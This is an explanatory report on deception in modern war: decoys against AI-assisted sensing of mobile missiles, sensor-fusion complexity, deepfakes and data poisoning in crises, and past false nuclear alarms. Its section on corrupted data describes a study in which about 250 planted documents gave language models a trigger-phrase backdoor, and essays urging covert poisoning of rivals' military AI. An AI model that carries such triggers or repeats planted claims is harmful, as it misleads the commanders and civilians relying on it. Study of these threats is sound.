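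The French Army wants to use deception to blind or mislead an enemy's sensors for long enough to launch an attack. General Bruno Baratz, who heads its Future Combat Command, argues that drones and precise weapons have produced a stalemate like that of the First World War, because any force that gathers for an attack exposes itself to destruction. Ruitenberg (2026), in *French Army wants to keep adversaries guessing on see-through battlefield*, quotes Baratz as wanting to recreate "a bit of opacity" so that troops can concentrate again.

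The deception methods on show in September 2026 were familiar. A brigade in Besançon displayed inflatable copies of its Caesar howitzer and a light armoured vehicle, and Baratz spoke of simulating command posts to deceive an enemy listening for signals. Baratz mentioned AI mainly as an aid to the side searching for targets, since image analysis is starting to reveal what lies under trees. If that analysis improves, hiding will become harder and French units will depend more on false targets.

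### What can be inferred

Attackers can still achieve surprise under dense surveillance, mainly because sensors record positions better than intentions. Russia could see troops near Sumy and lorries on its roads without knowing what they were for, and better cameras alone would not have revealed their purpose. However, these cases are a biased sample. Governments publicise deceptions that succeed, while a failed one may leave no public trace or look like an ordinary defeat, so we can't use the public record to estimate how often an attacker should expect to achieve surprise.

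Much more evidence supports the claim that cheap decoys drain defences, since Russia has launched them by the thousand for more than two years. Its continued use of them suggests that it finds them worthwhile. But it has also armed some of its decoys and shifted much of its effort to fast jets, which it probably would not have done if unarmed foam drones were still opening enough gaps by themselves.

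There is little evidence of AI-made deception in combat. Analysts who have found AI in the Ukraine war's falsehoods have mostly found it in fabricated video. *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* (Katola, 2026) gives the example of a strike clip from November 2026 that the ISW cited as doctored. Secrecy could explain part of the lack of evidence, since a program that chose where to put decoys would leave no trace in the wreckage. Ryan and Singer also say that only a handful of the tens of thousands of open-source reports on lessons from Ukraine have explored deception. But armies have also had little need for AI so far, because a lens, a recording or a false radio call was enough.

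## Does AI favour those who hide or those who search?

In recent wars, militaries mostly used deception against people and fairly simple sensors. Strategists disagree about what will happen when AI can process data from thousands of sensors at once. Some expect it to expose the mobile missiles and submarines that nuclear powers count on to survive an attack. Geist thinks AI will help those who hide more than those who search. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), a RAND team that includes Geist, list hiding versus finding among four military competitions that AI could reshape, and describe their assessment as preliminary.

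### The case for the searchers

States protect nuclear weapons mainly by hardening them, in concrete silos for example, or by concealing them. Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* ("counterforce" means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons) that the computer revolution has undercut both methods. More accurate missiles can destroy hardened sites, and better remote sensing can find concealed weapons.

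Russia and China keep many of their missiles moving on lorries, which makes them hard to find. Gottemoeller, a former American arms-control negotiator, argues in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) that this protection has begun to erode. Commercial satellites already photograph the same place several times a day, other sensors work at night and through cloud, and AI can sort the images quickly. She expects all five officially recognised nuclear powers to lose their assured ability to retaliate, at about the same time, in the early to mid-2040s.

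Quick analysis matters because a moving launcher could soon be almost anywhere. If it drives at speed *v* and the searcher's information is *t* hours old, the area to search is

$$A = \pi (v\,t)^2$$

provided the launcher can drive in any direction. At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher last seen 30 minutes ago could be anywhere in an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. Cutting the delay to 10 minutes shrinks the area to about 140 square kilometres. The same formula shows how far satellites have to go. If one passes every four hours, the launcher can be 160 kilometres away before the next picture. Gottemoeller accepts that real-time tracking will take time to arrive.

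During the Cold War, satellites passed over only occasionally and agents seldom reported. Bracken (2020), in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, expects searchers to fill such gaps with other sources, including drone video, phone tracking, security cameras, hacked computers and informants. Bracken thinks the breakthrough would come from combining many kinds of sensor, which could now "touch" a target repeatedly, with AI deciding where to point them and passing the results to weapons. Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, summarises other analysts' view that AI could also learn a force's routines for scattering its launchers. Lin also quotes the scholar James Johnson, who argues that AI could make the hunt for mobile nuclear weapons "faster, cheaper, and more effective than before".

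The case is weaker for submarines. Gottemoeller has long doubted that anyone could make the sea transparent, but wonders whether quantum sensors, which can measure extremely faint signals, will change that. The United States did at times trail every Soviet missile submarine on patrol during the Cold War, according to a letter published by the American Physical Society. But modern submarines are much quieter, and Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) object in *New Era or New Error?* that Lieber and Press give no technically valid basis for doubting that American ones would survive.

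*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) notes that forecasts of this kind assume an attacker will have full use of its sensors and data, without interference from the opponent. Geist's reply begins with that interference.

### Geist's reply

In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the U.S. Air Force, predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. That period has passed, and large forces still achieve surprise. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, argue that such predictions owed more to wishful thinking than to technical assessment. Geist developed the argument in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023).

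A searcher's data may be false. Suppose a searcher thinks there is an even chance that a launcher is in a certain forest, and then five sources report that it is there. If each source is right 80 per cent of the time and they make their mistakes independently, each report multiplies the odds by four, so five reports raise them to 1,024 to 1. If the hider planted all five, they may be no evidence at all. The reports look the same in both cases, so the searcher needs some basis outside the data for deciding which sources to trust. Collecting more reports doesn't solve the problem, because the hider may have planted those too.

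Searchers do have outside knowledge, though. They can examine captured decoys and recruit spies, and they know that a light dummy leaves shallower tracks than a loaded launcher. Any of this evidence may mislead them, as Lin points out, but uncertain evidence can still support a good estimate. Geist gives strong reasons to doubt that searchers can be certain, but the argument is weaker if they would accept being right most of the time.

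The second reason is that hiders can study their own forces. A state can model in detail how its launchers look and behave, and test countermeasures against a simulated search. The searcher has to build its model from incomplete, noisy and possibly false data. Lin finds this argument persuasive, and adds that states have repeatedly answered new threats of this sort. When radar exposed bombers, for example, air forces responded with jamming, strips of reflective material and low flying.

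But hiders, like the designers of adversarial camouflage, rarely know exactly which software they have to fool. Geist and Blumenthal themselves quote Bracken's remark that it is hard to prove a deception will really work. Nobody has measured whether the hider's better knowledge of what a real launcher looks like is worth more than the searcher's better knowledge of what will set off an alarm. The trailing of Soviet submarines shows that a hider can fall behind for years.

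### The fog-of-war machine

Geist and Blumenthal think machine learning could make deception systematic. They coined the term "fog of war machine" for an automated planner designed to degrade an opponent's knowledge. Their main example of the machine learning involved is the generative adversarial network, in which one program produces fakes, another tries to tell them from genuine examples, and each improves by learning from the other's results. The method became known for producing photographs of people who do not exist. Geist and Blumenthal expect states to adapt it to fake the signatures of important military targets.

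AI-generated output can confuse an opponent without resembling anything. In 2019 an image circulated online that looked at first like an ordinary room but contained no recognisable objects. Geist and Blumenthal suggest that an army could create the same effect on the ground with decoys, false radio traffic and carefully placed real equipment, so that neither software nor analysts could interpret the scene. This would be an extreme form of ambiguity-increasing deception. However, a baffling scene attracts attention, and an opponent with enough weapons could attack everything in it.

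They also propose ways to defeat software that detects fakes. Such software needs genuine examples for comparison, so the hider should let the opponent collect as few as possible. The hider could also add artificial flaws to its real signals, such as radio traffic, so that they contain the same errors as the fakes.

According to Insight Turkey's review of Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, the book's fog-of-war machine is a collection of methods that includes AI-generated images, counterfeit radio signals, physical objects that trick classifiers, and false information fed to the opponent in real time. The deceiver tries to create situations with several reasonable interpretations, none of which the opponent can quickly confirm or reject. Geist calls this "engineered multistability". The book predicts a "deception-dominant world" in which states protect themselves mainly by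 limiting what their opponents can know.

No public evidence shows that any state has built such a machine. Researchers have tested some possible parts separately, such as planners that hide a destination and software that forges a radio's fingerprint, mostly in simulations or over a few metres. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, contrasts Geist's view with that of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who fear that the prospect of superintelligent AI could open the way to a disarming strike. Lonergan argues that there is no single answer, because "military AI" covers many tools and states perceive threats differently.

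### How decoys swamp a classifier

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the quality of the decoys. Suppose a state has 20 real launchers and 200 decoys, and the opponent's classifier flags 90 per cent of the launchers and 10 per cent of the decoys. It raises 18 correct alarms and 20 false ones, so it is right in 18 of 38 alarms, or 47 per cent. In general, the share of alarms that are correct is

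$$\frac{t\,N}{t\,N + f\,D}$$

- *N* is the number of launchers and *D* the number of decoys.
- *t* is the share of launchers that the classifier flags.
- *f* is the share of decoys that it flags.

If better decoys fool the classifier half the time, it raises 100 false alarms, and only 18 of its 118 alarms, or 15 per cent, are correct. The classifier still recognises launchers as well as before, but decoys are so numerous that most of its alarms are false. A classifier that did very well in a test with equal numbers of launchers and decoys would have the same problem.

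The many sensors Bracken describes could help the searcher overcome this problem. Suppose three sensors each perform like the first classifier and make mistakes independently, and the searcher raises an alarm only when at least two of them detect a target. The table compares this rule with using a single sensor.

| Searcher's method | How often a decoy fools each sensor | Launchers flagged (of 20) | Decoys flagged (of 200) | Alarms that are correct |
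|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10% | 18 | 20 | 47% |
| One sensor | 50% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| Two of three sensors | 10% for all three | 19.4 | 5.6 | 78% |
| Two of three sensors | 50% for one, 10% for the others | 19.4 | 20 | 49% |
| Two of three sensors | 50% for all three | 19.4 | 100 | 16% |

Combining sensors helps a great deal against crude decoys but hardly at all against decoys that are convincing to every sensor. This is the numerical version of Jones's lemma. The calculation also overstates the searcher's chances, because real sensors often fail together. For example, a thick forest can hide a launcher from both a camera and a heat sensor.

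Low accuracy may not deter an attacker, however. Every launcher is still among the 118 flagged sites, and a state with hundreds of accurate weapons could strike them all. The decoys protect the launchers only if the attacker has too few weapons, is unwilling to use so many, or cannot strike before the launchers move.

### Why combining reports is computationally hard

Geist's third argument comes from theoretical computer science. A searcher with many sensors has to work out which reports refer to the same object, a task that engineers call multisource-multitarget information fusion. If two sensors each report ten vehicles, there are about 3.6 million ways to match their reports. A third sensor raises the number to about 13 trillion, and a fourth to about 48 million trillion. With *n* vehicles and *s* sensors, the number is (*n*!)<sup>*s*−1</sup>, where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers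 from 1 to *n*.

For two sensors, a standard method finds the best pairing without trying them all, so a large number of possible pairings doesn't by itself make the problem hard. For three or more, the general problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case of it would also give a fast method for every problem in NP, the family of problems whose answers a computer can check quickly. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists for NP-hard problems, but nobody has proved it.

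Reports from each new sensor rule out some false pictures of the battlefield but add to the work of finding the true one. Geist argues that this work can grow faster than computing power, so that the answer comes too late to use, as in the review's example of a calculation that takes a billion years.

Lin raises two objections. The first is that NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and a commander may never meet one. Suppose the ten vehicles are travelling in five pairs, with many kilometres between one pair and the next. A report from one pair can't belong to another, so the computer can treat each pair separately. With three sensors, each pair has only four possible matchings, so the computer examines 20 possibilities instead of 13 trillion.

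The hider, however, influences which cases arise, for example by driving decoys close to real launchers so that many reports could plausibly match. Geist and Blumenthal say that today's fusion software works fairly well with little clutter but gets worse rapidly as clutter increases. A searcher can't assume average conditions when its opponent is trying to create bad ones. But the hider has to produce the clutter with real vehicles on real roads, and may not know which arrangement would make the software perform worst.

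Lin's second objection is that an approximate answer may be good enough, and that computers can often find one with far less work. Some methods guarantee an answer within a known factor of the best one, but only if the designers' simplifying assumptions are right. Geist and Blumenthal see the approximations as a weakness that a deceiver could exploit, because approximations sometimes give wrong answers even with good data. A good overall score can also hide the most important error, as when a picture places 19 of 20 launchers correctly but leaves one able to fire.

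### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Until October 2026, many researchers assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than the assumption that P and NP differ. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether some setting of *n* yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Trying every setting takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. Under the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps for some fixed *c* above zero, so the work always multiplies at a steady rate as variables are added.

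OpenAI refuted it on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published its own refutation, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the next day. As the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, OpenAI's method needs roughly this many steps:

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The algorithm will not help anyone find missiles faster, because the saving is tiny at any realistic input size. The exponent still grows with *n*, but more slowly than *n* itself. If we ignore the constant hidden in the *O* and take logarithms to base 2, the exponent still equals *n* at 65,536 variables and falls to half of *n* only at 2<sup>256</sup> variables, a number with 78 digits. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider worked out from OpenAI's own settings that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input that would fit in a computer's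 memory.

An NP-hard problem still has no fast method for every case unless P equals NP, but after this result nobody can assume that the time needed is exponential. For example, a method that took 2<sup>√*n*</sup> steps would need 1,024 steps for 100 variables, while trying every setting would take about 10<sup>30</sup>. Such a method would be consistent with P and NP being different, because its running time eventually outgrows every fixed power of *n*. Fortnow's co-blogger, Bill Gasarch, suggests replacing the old hypothesis with a weaker one, that for some *c* between 0 and 1 no method solves 3-SAT within about 2<sup>*n*<sup>*c*</sup></sup> steps. Anyone who argues that fusion must become hopeless as sensors multiply now has to show it for the fusion problem itself.

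The refutation doesn't carry over easily to other problems. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for the travelling-salesman problem, because rewriting that problem as 3-SAT adds too many variables. Fusion seems likely to have the same difficulty. The most direct translation needs one variable for each possible combination of three reports, or 1,000 variables for ten vehicles and three sensors. Those variables have 2<sup>1,000</sup> possible settings, compared with about 2<sup>44</sup> matchings in the original problem.

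Approximation has limits too. A searcher who wants to watch the fewest road junctions that cover at least one end of every road can use a simple method that never needs more than twice the minimum. The Unique Games Conjecture, which became a theorem in October 2026, implies that no fast method can guarantee a better ratio in every case unless P equals NP. This supports Geist, but again only for the worst cases. Fortnow has since written that P and NP could differ while practical software still handles the problems people care about. Complexity theory can therefore show that perfect surveillance is out of reach in general, but not that a particular missile force is safe. Geist's stronger argument is the possibility of planted data, which no amount of computing removes.

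### The hunt for Iraqi Scuds

The 1991 Gulf War is the best-known real test. Iraq fired nearly 90 modified Scud ballistic missiles at Israel, Saudi Arabia and their neighbours, mostly from lorry-mounted launchers. The American-led coalition controlled the air and was searching largely open desert, which should have favoured it. Its aircraft made well over a thousand strikes on launchers and other missile targets, and crews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers.

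After the war, the Gulf War Air Power Survey, which the U.S. Air Force commissioned, could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed even one launcher. It concluded that most of the objects hit were probably decoys, or tanker lorries and other vehicles with similar heat and radar signatures. Even if ten of the 80 reports had been right, the crews' accuracy would have been only one in eight, slightly worse than the classifier's against good decoys.

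Decoys were only part of the reason. Iraqi crews hid their launchers under bridges and in culverts, came out to fire and drove away within minutes. Pilots saw about 40 launches but could identify a target well enough to release weapons only eight times. The hunt therefore can't show how much the decoys contributed on their own.

Iraq fired less often after the first ten days or so, probably in part because the search forced its crews to spend more time hiding. That is a worthwhile result in a conventional war, but an attacker who wants to prevent a nuclear response needs much more, because a few surviving launchers could be enough to retaliate.

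The 1991 test is dated for both sides. The coalition had few drones, far fewer satellites than exist today and no software that could sort thousands of images. Iraq also used old methods, and had no AI to design or coordinate its decoys. In Bracken's view, new reconnaissance technology has overcome many of the limits that once made moving targets almost impossible to hit. Drones have exposed large equipment near the front in Ukraine, but to expose nuclear launchers they would have to keep watch for days deep inside Russia or China, over territory that air defences protect. Satellites can pass over that territory freely, but so far each one observes a given place only at intervals.

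## Could false images, voices or data drive a crisis?

A false video, phone call or database entry can reach people or software directly, while decoys and false radio signals must first fool an opponent's sensors. It could push a crisis towards war if leaders believe it, if the public believes it and demands a response, or if an AI system uses it and gives commanders bad advice. AI-made fakes have spread widely in recent wars, but there is no public evidence that a government has used force because of one. The closest cases were a hoax phone call in 2008, which didn't require AI, and a chatbot's mistake in 2026, in which no enemy seems to have been involved.

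### False messages to soldiers and leaders

A deepfake is a video, image or voice recording that a generative model has made or altered to show someone doing or saying something they never did. On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion began, a deepfake showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022) explained the same day that hackers had spread the message through the news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24.

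The Quint's *Deepfake Video of President Zelenskyy Shared to Claim He Was Surrendering* reports that the Ukrainian government had warned on 2 March that Russia might fake a surrender in this way. Zelensky denied the message on Telegram within the day, and the fact-checking company Logically notes that Meta, which owns Facebook, announced the video's removal on 17 March. There is no public record of a Ukrainian unit surrendering because of the video. In Fortune (2022), John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab, a research group that studies digital attacks, attributed the video's failure to its crudeness and the fast reply, and warned against assuming that later fakes would be "so badly executed".

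Fakes have since become much better. In August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, head of U.S. Special Operations Command, told a conference in Honolulu about AI pranks by members of his staff. He said people outside the group probably could not have spotted the fakes, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*.

A private call may be more dangerous than a public video, because no journalist or fact-checker hears it. In mid-2025 someone used AI to imitate the voice and writing of Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, and contacted three foreign ministers. American officials said the attempts failed.

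In late November 2008, after militants from Pakistan attacked Mumbai, a hoax caller claiming to be India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, with military action. Pakistan, a nuclear-armed state, put its air force on high alert. The American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, then telephoned the real minister, Pranab Mukherjee, who denied making the call. The hoax did not involve AI. Voice cloning would make such a hoax easier to repeat, but it would not stop officials from checking through another channel, as Rice did.

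### Fakes that reach the public

A leader who knows that a video is false may still face millions of people who believe it. Backing down looks weak if voters think the enemy has just bombed a city, and a correction often reaches fewer people than the original.

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 should have been a good test of whether false media can drive a crisis, since both are nuclear powers and both publics were angry. One altered video made Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, appear to admit the loss of two fighter jets. Some Indian news outlets repeated it, and it drew hundreds of thousands of views. Researchers exposed it within about a day by finding the original footage, from a 2024 press conference. Indian television channels also falsely reported that India's navy had attacked Karachi, a claim that did not depend on AI.

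Neither government is known to have ordered an attack because of the fakes, and the two sides agreed a ceasefire on 10 May after their military operations chiefs spoke by telephone. It's hard to say whether the fakes made that agreement harder to reach. A false Pakistani admission of losses could even have made it easier for India to stop, because it looked like an Indian success. Days after the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, praised the air force in the Senate by quoting a fabricated front page of a British newspaper. The Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* exposed the fake.

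During the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, AI-generated pictures purported to show that Iran had shot down Israeli F-35 fighters. Israel knew where its aircraft were, so the pictures could mislead onlookers but not the Israeli command. Fabricated satellite images appeared in the 2026 war. Early on, the *Tehran Times*, an Iranian newspaper, posted one that it said showed a destroyed American radar in Qatar. Researchers found that it was an older Google Earth picture of a base in Bahrain, altered with AI. Satellite pictures look like neutral records, and few viewers can order a second one to compare. States with their own satellites can check for themselves, but a treaty partner without good ones would be more exposed to this kind of deception.

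Much of the false footage is still recycled rather than generated. Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of ‘US strikes on Iran’* (2026), a British fact-check from October, found that the video mixed clips from Lebanon and Gaza with fake material.

In August 2026 President Trump shared an AI video that appeared to claim, falsely, that the United States had bombed Iran's Kharg Island. Walker (2026) noted in *Trump Shares AI Video* that it was not immediately clear whether Trump thought the video was real. Iran could check the claim by contacting people on the island, and governments can usually check fakes about events on their own territory this easily. A fake about an opponent's plans, such as a recording of a general ordering an attack for tomorrow, is much harder to disprove, because only the opponent knows the truth and it has reason to deny the plan whether or not it is real.

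A government that wants war can also knowingly use a fake as a pretext. In early February 2022 American officials said that Russia was planning to film a staged Ukrainian attack, with actors and corpses, as an excuse to invade. No such film is known to have appeared. Russia invaded three weeks later anyway, so this pretext can't have mattered much to the decision.

### Corrupted data in systems that advise commanders

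Data poisoning means corrupting the data from which an AI system learns or draws its conclusions. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) explains that poisoning, unlike a deepfake, can deceive people who never see the false material. They may see only a search result or recommendation from a system that has already absorbed it.

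An attacker can poison a system at several points. Mislabelled pictures slipped into a detector's training set could train it to classify launchers with a particular marking as lorries. An attacker could also tamper with a ready-made model that an armed force downloads and adapts, or plant documents that a system will look up to answer questions.

Poisoning a large language model's training takes less material than the model's size suggests. In a 2025 experiment, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of four sizes, the largest with 13 billion parameters. About 250 planted documents were enough to make each model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase, and the larger models did not need more. The experiment did not try to make a model give plausible but wrong military advice, which would be harder to do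 and harder to notice than gibberish.

People can plant false documents for a system to look up without having access to its training. *How one invented claim becomes a chatbot's confident answer in cognitive warfare* (Mukhina, 2026) reports a warning from Ukraine's drone commander, Robert Brovdi, that Russia is publishing millions of fake articles so that chatbots will repeat its claims as fact. Ukraine has an interest in making this accusation, but chatbots do repeat wartime falsehoods. In June 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested 11 chatbots on false claims then in circulation (NewsGuard, 2025). Of 330 answers, 94 (28 per cent) contained false information and 198 (60 per cent) refuted the claim. The chatbots most often repeated the claim that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown into Iran to support its government. NewsGuard tested only claims that were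 already spreading, on several subjects besides the war, so the rate doesn't apply to chatbots' answers in general.

Armed forces are adopting decision-support systems, which process large amounts of data and recommend actions to commanders. IAPS's policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* lists unintended escalation among the possible results of their errors, even where a human formally stays in control. In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argued in November that the spread of these systems makes data corruption a military strategy in its own right. They cite the American use of the Maven Smart System for targeting in Iran, similar systems in Russia, China and Israel, and reports that Iran used commercial AI models to find American bases. When an army relies on such analysis, its opponent has a reason to attack the data, which could also harm civilians who use it.

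*Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), an essay from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, urges the United States to covertly corrupt rivals' military AI by poisoning its data. A later essay from the same centre, *Poisoned Wells Before The War*, warns that military and civilian bodies reuse each other's data, so poison meant for a targeting system can end up in a humanitarian one, and it is very hard to remove once a model has learned from it. Poisoning could also destabilise a crisis. A state that discovers during a crisis that someone has corrupted its targeting data may conclude that an attack is coming, even if the opponent planted the corruption years earlier as a precaution.

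There is no public case of an enemy poisoning a commander's AI system. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) says it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered this problem in its own systems. The article also criticizes the Pentagon for spending its detection money on spotting fake images, which the article argues is the easier task.

The best evidence of what might happen comes from an accident. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that armed Americans were preparing to board the ship and military planes were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. The officials found that an analyst at a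 special operations command had written it using a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report "almost started a war". CNN did not say what the ship was really carrying (*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, The Straits Times, 2026), and the American command for the region did not immediately comment.

The report circulated as ordinary intelligence, and officials learned of the chatbot's role only when they investigated. An enemy who planted the same error could benefit if an analyst wrote up the chatbot's answer and senior readers saw an official report with no sign of where the claim came from. A person did catch the mistake, but very late.

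### When genuine evidence looks fake

Deepfakes can also do harm by giving people a reason to reject what is true. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit this gives liars the "liar's dividend". In Gabon, President Ali Bongo had been out of public view since a stroke when the government released a New Year video of him at the end of 2018. Bongo looked stiff, and some opponents called the video a deepfake. A week later a group of soldiers tried to seize power, citing the speech as evidence that he was unfit to govern. The coup failed within hours, and later technical checks found no clear sign of manipulation. The soldiers had other grievances, so doubts about the video were at most one cause of the coup attempt.

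Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, argue that generative AI lets every side in a war cast lasting doubt on documented facts. They begin with the American strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. Some chatbots added to the confusion by telling users that a genuine photograph of the victims' graves came from another country.

A short calculation shows how fakes weaken real evidence. Suppose a clip appears that seems to show an opponent preparing to attack. The probability that an attack really is coming is

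$$\frac{a\,p}{a\,p + b\,(1-p)}$$

- *p* is the leaders' estimate before they saw the clip.
- *a* is the chance that such a clip would appear if an attack were coming.
- *b* is the chance that one would appear if no attack were coming, because someone had faked it.

With *p* at 1 per cent and *a* at 90 per cent, the clip raises the estimate to 48 per cent if fakes are rare and *b* is 1 per cent. That is well above the 30 per cent at which striking first looked better for a state able to destroy most of its opponent's missiles, but below the 90 per cent for a state unable to do so. If fakes are common and *b* is 30 per cent, the clip raises the estimate only to 3 per cent. Common fakes therefore make a false alarm less likely, but leaders will also dismiss a genuine clip.

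Losing trust in images matters most when a government needs to convince others. In October 1962 the American ambassador to the United Nations, Adlai Stevenson, showed the Security Council aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba, which helped win support for the American position. An opponent could now claim that AI had made the pictures. Governments had reason to doubt such evidence even before AI. In April 1961 Stevenson had shown the UN a photograph of a bomber supposedly flown by a Cuban defector, but the plane belonged to the CIA's operation against Cuba.

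Bradley's warning in August was mostly about this kind of damage. Bradley said that doubt about digital information would weaken America's ability to unite its partners to deter or resist an attack, and that exposing hostile acts early and credibly was an advantage. The Intercept (2023) reported that Bradley's command was seeking deepfake technology for its own operations, and quoted the researcher Chris Meserole's objection that deepfakes cast doubt on all information, "whether real or synthetic". If an opponent caught the command using such tools, the next genuine American evidence would be easier to dismiss.

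### Why the alarm outruns the record

Most known wartime fakes were exposed within hours or days, and their targets could usually check with their own forces, intelligence services or foreign counterparts. A viral video is a weak reason for anyone with such sources to go to war. The main claim that AI-enabled deception makes a large conflict more likely therefore rests more on officials' judgement than on any documented case.

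However, the public record contains only the fakes that someone caught. It would not include a forged document that went undetected in an intelligence file, and a government that had acted on one would probably not announce it. A crisis can also make it harder to expose fakes quickly. Zelensky could reply at once because Ukraine's communications were working, whereas Iran cut off most of its internet access for several days in June 2025. Governments may also lack staff to look for fakes. A former State Department intelligence official told Defense One that the United States had dismantled offices that tracked foreign influence and was now "largely flying blind".

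The other difficulty is exposing false information in time. Researchers needed about a day to expose the Chaudhry video, and American officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship when planes were already in the air. A leader who believes that missiles are on their way may have less than half an hour to decide how to respond.

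## Could deception cause a false warning of attack, or hide a real one?

Deception could do either, though there is no public case of an enemy causing a false warning of nuclear attack. The known false alarms came from test software, a faulty chip, sunlight and a research rocket. Deception has hidden real attacks in conventional war. By October 1973, Egypt had held so many exercises near the Suez Canal that Israel mistook Egypt's final attack preparations for another exercise.

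### How missile warning works

Infrared satellites can detect the hot gas from a ballistic missile's engine soon after launch. Minutes later, once the missile has risen above the horizon, ground radars can track it. The satellite and the radar rely on different physical effects, so a reflection that fools one should not fool the other. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) call this cross-check a critical feature of the American system. A missile from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine offshore could have arrived much sooner.

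The warning satellites can't report every bright spot. In 1980 the system compared each one with the heat patterns of earlier Soviet missiles, but other things on the ground and in the atmosphere can look similar. A strict setting misses launches, but loosening it too much gives the staff more reports than they can handle.

People then assessed what was left in up to three stages. Duty officers at four command posts first held a "missile display conference". If the head of NORAD, the American-Canadian command that ran the warning system, thought a threat possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior officers. A "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president. Between January 1979 and June 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, officers held 3,703 routine conferences and 147 about possible threats to North America. Four cases went to the second stage, and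 none had ever reached the third.

One of those four involved real missiles. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched several from near the Kuril Islands, as it often did in training, but the range of possible paths for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The White House aide William Odom reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that the conference ended five minutes later, when it was clear the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

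Soviet procedure put less weight on the alarm. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) explains that a serious alarm would have led to a call between the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. They could issue a "preliminary command", which made a launch possible without ordering one. The General Staff would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. This system is hard to trick into launching, because a deceiver can't fake the explosions. Since 2020, however, Russia's published doctrine has also allowed a nuclear response to reliable data that missiles are on their way. Podvig thinks the basic procedure has probably not changed, though outsiders can't be sure.

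### Past false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Missile crews prepared to launch, ten fighters took off, and the president's nuclear command aircraft took off without him. The attack was a simulation. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) write in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that someone had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) disputes this, saying that test software somehow moved into the live display and that NORAD could never reproduce the failure. Officers checked the data coming directly from the satellites, which showed no launches. The radars had detected nothing either, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, and the officers cancelled the alert.

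The Soviet Union had made a similar mistake in January 1978. The commander of a radar site in the far east, showing the system to a visiting party official, ran training data that simulated an attack from China. The commander had not told headquarters, and the alarm reached the General Staff. Headquarters called it off about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

On 3 June 1980 screens at Strategic Air Command, which ran America's bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later showed more. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent test messages in the same format as a real warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip had failed and was replacing some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines. Within minutes the command posts concluded that the warning was false,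 because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts were receiving different numbers. The error returned on 6 June, when NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the cause.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the centre that received the satellite data, judged the alarm false. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. The system was also new and had known faults, and operators who checked its pictures could see no launch. Ground radar showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*.

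The probable cause, according to Forden and colleagues, was sunlight that high clouds over a missile base in Montana reflected into the satellite's sensor. The satellite, the base and the sun were almost exactly in line. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep sunlight out. A year later the Soviet Union began to keep another satellite where it had a very different view of the same bases.

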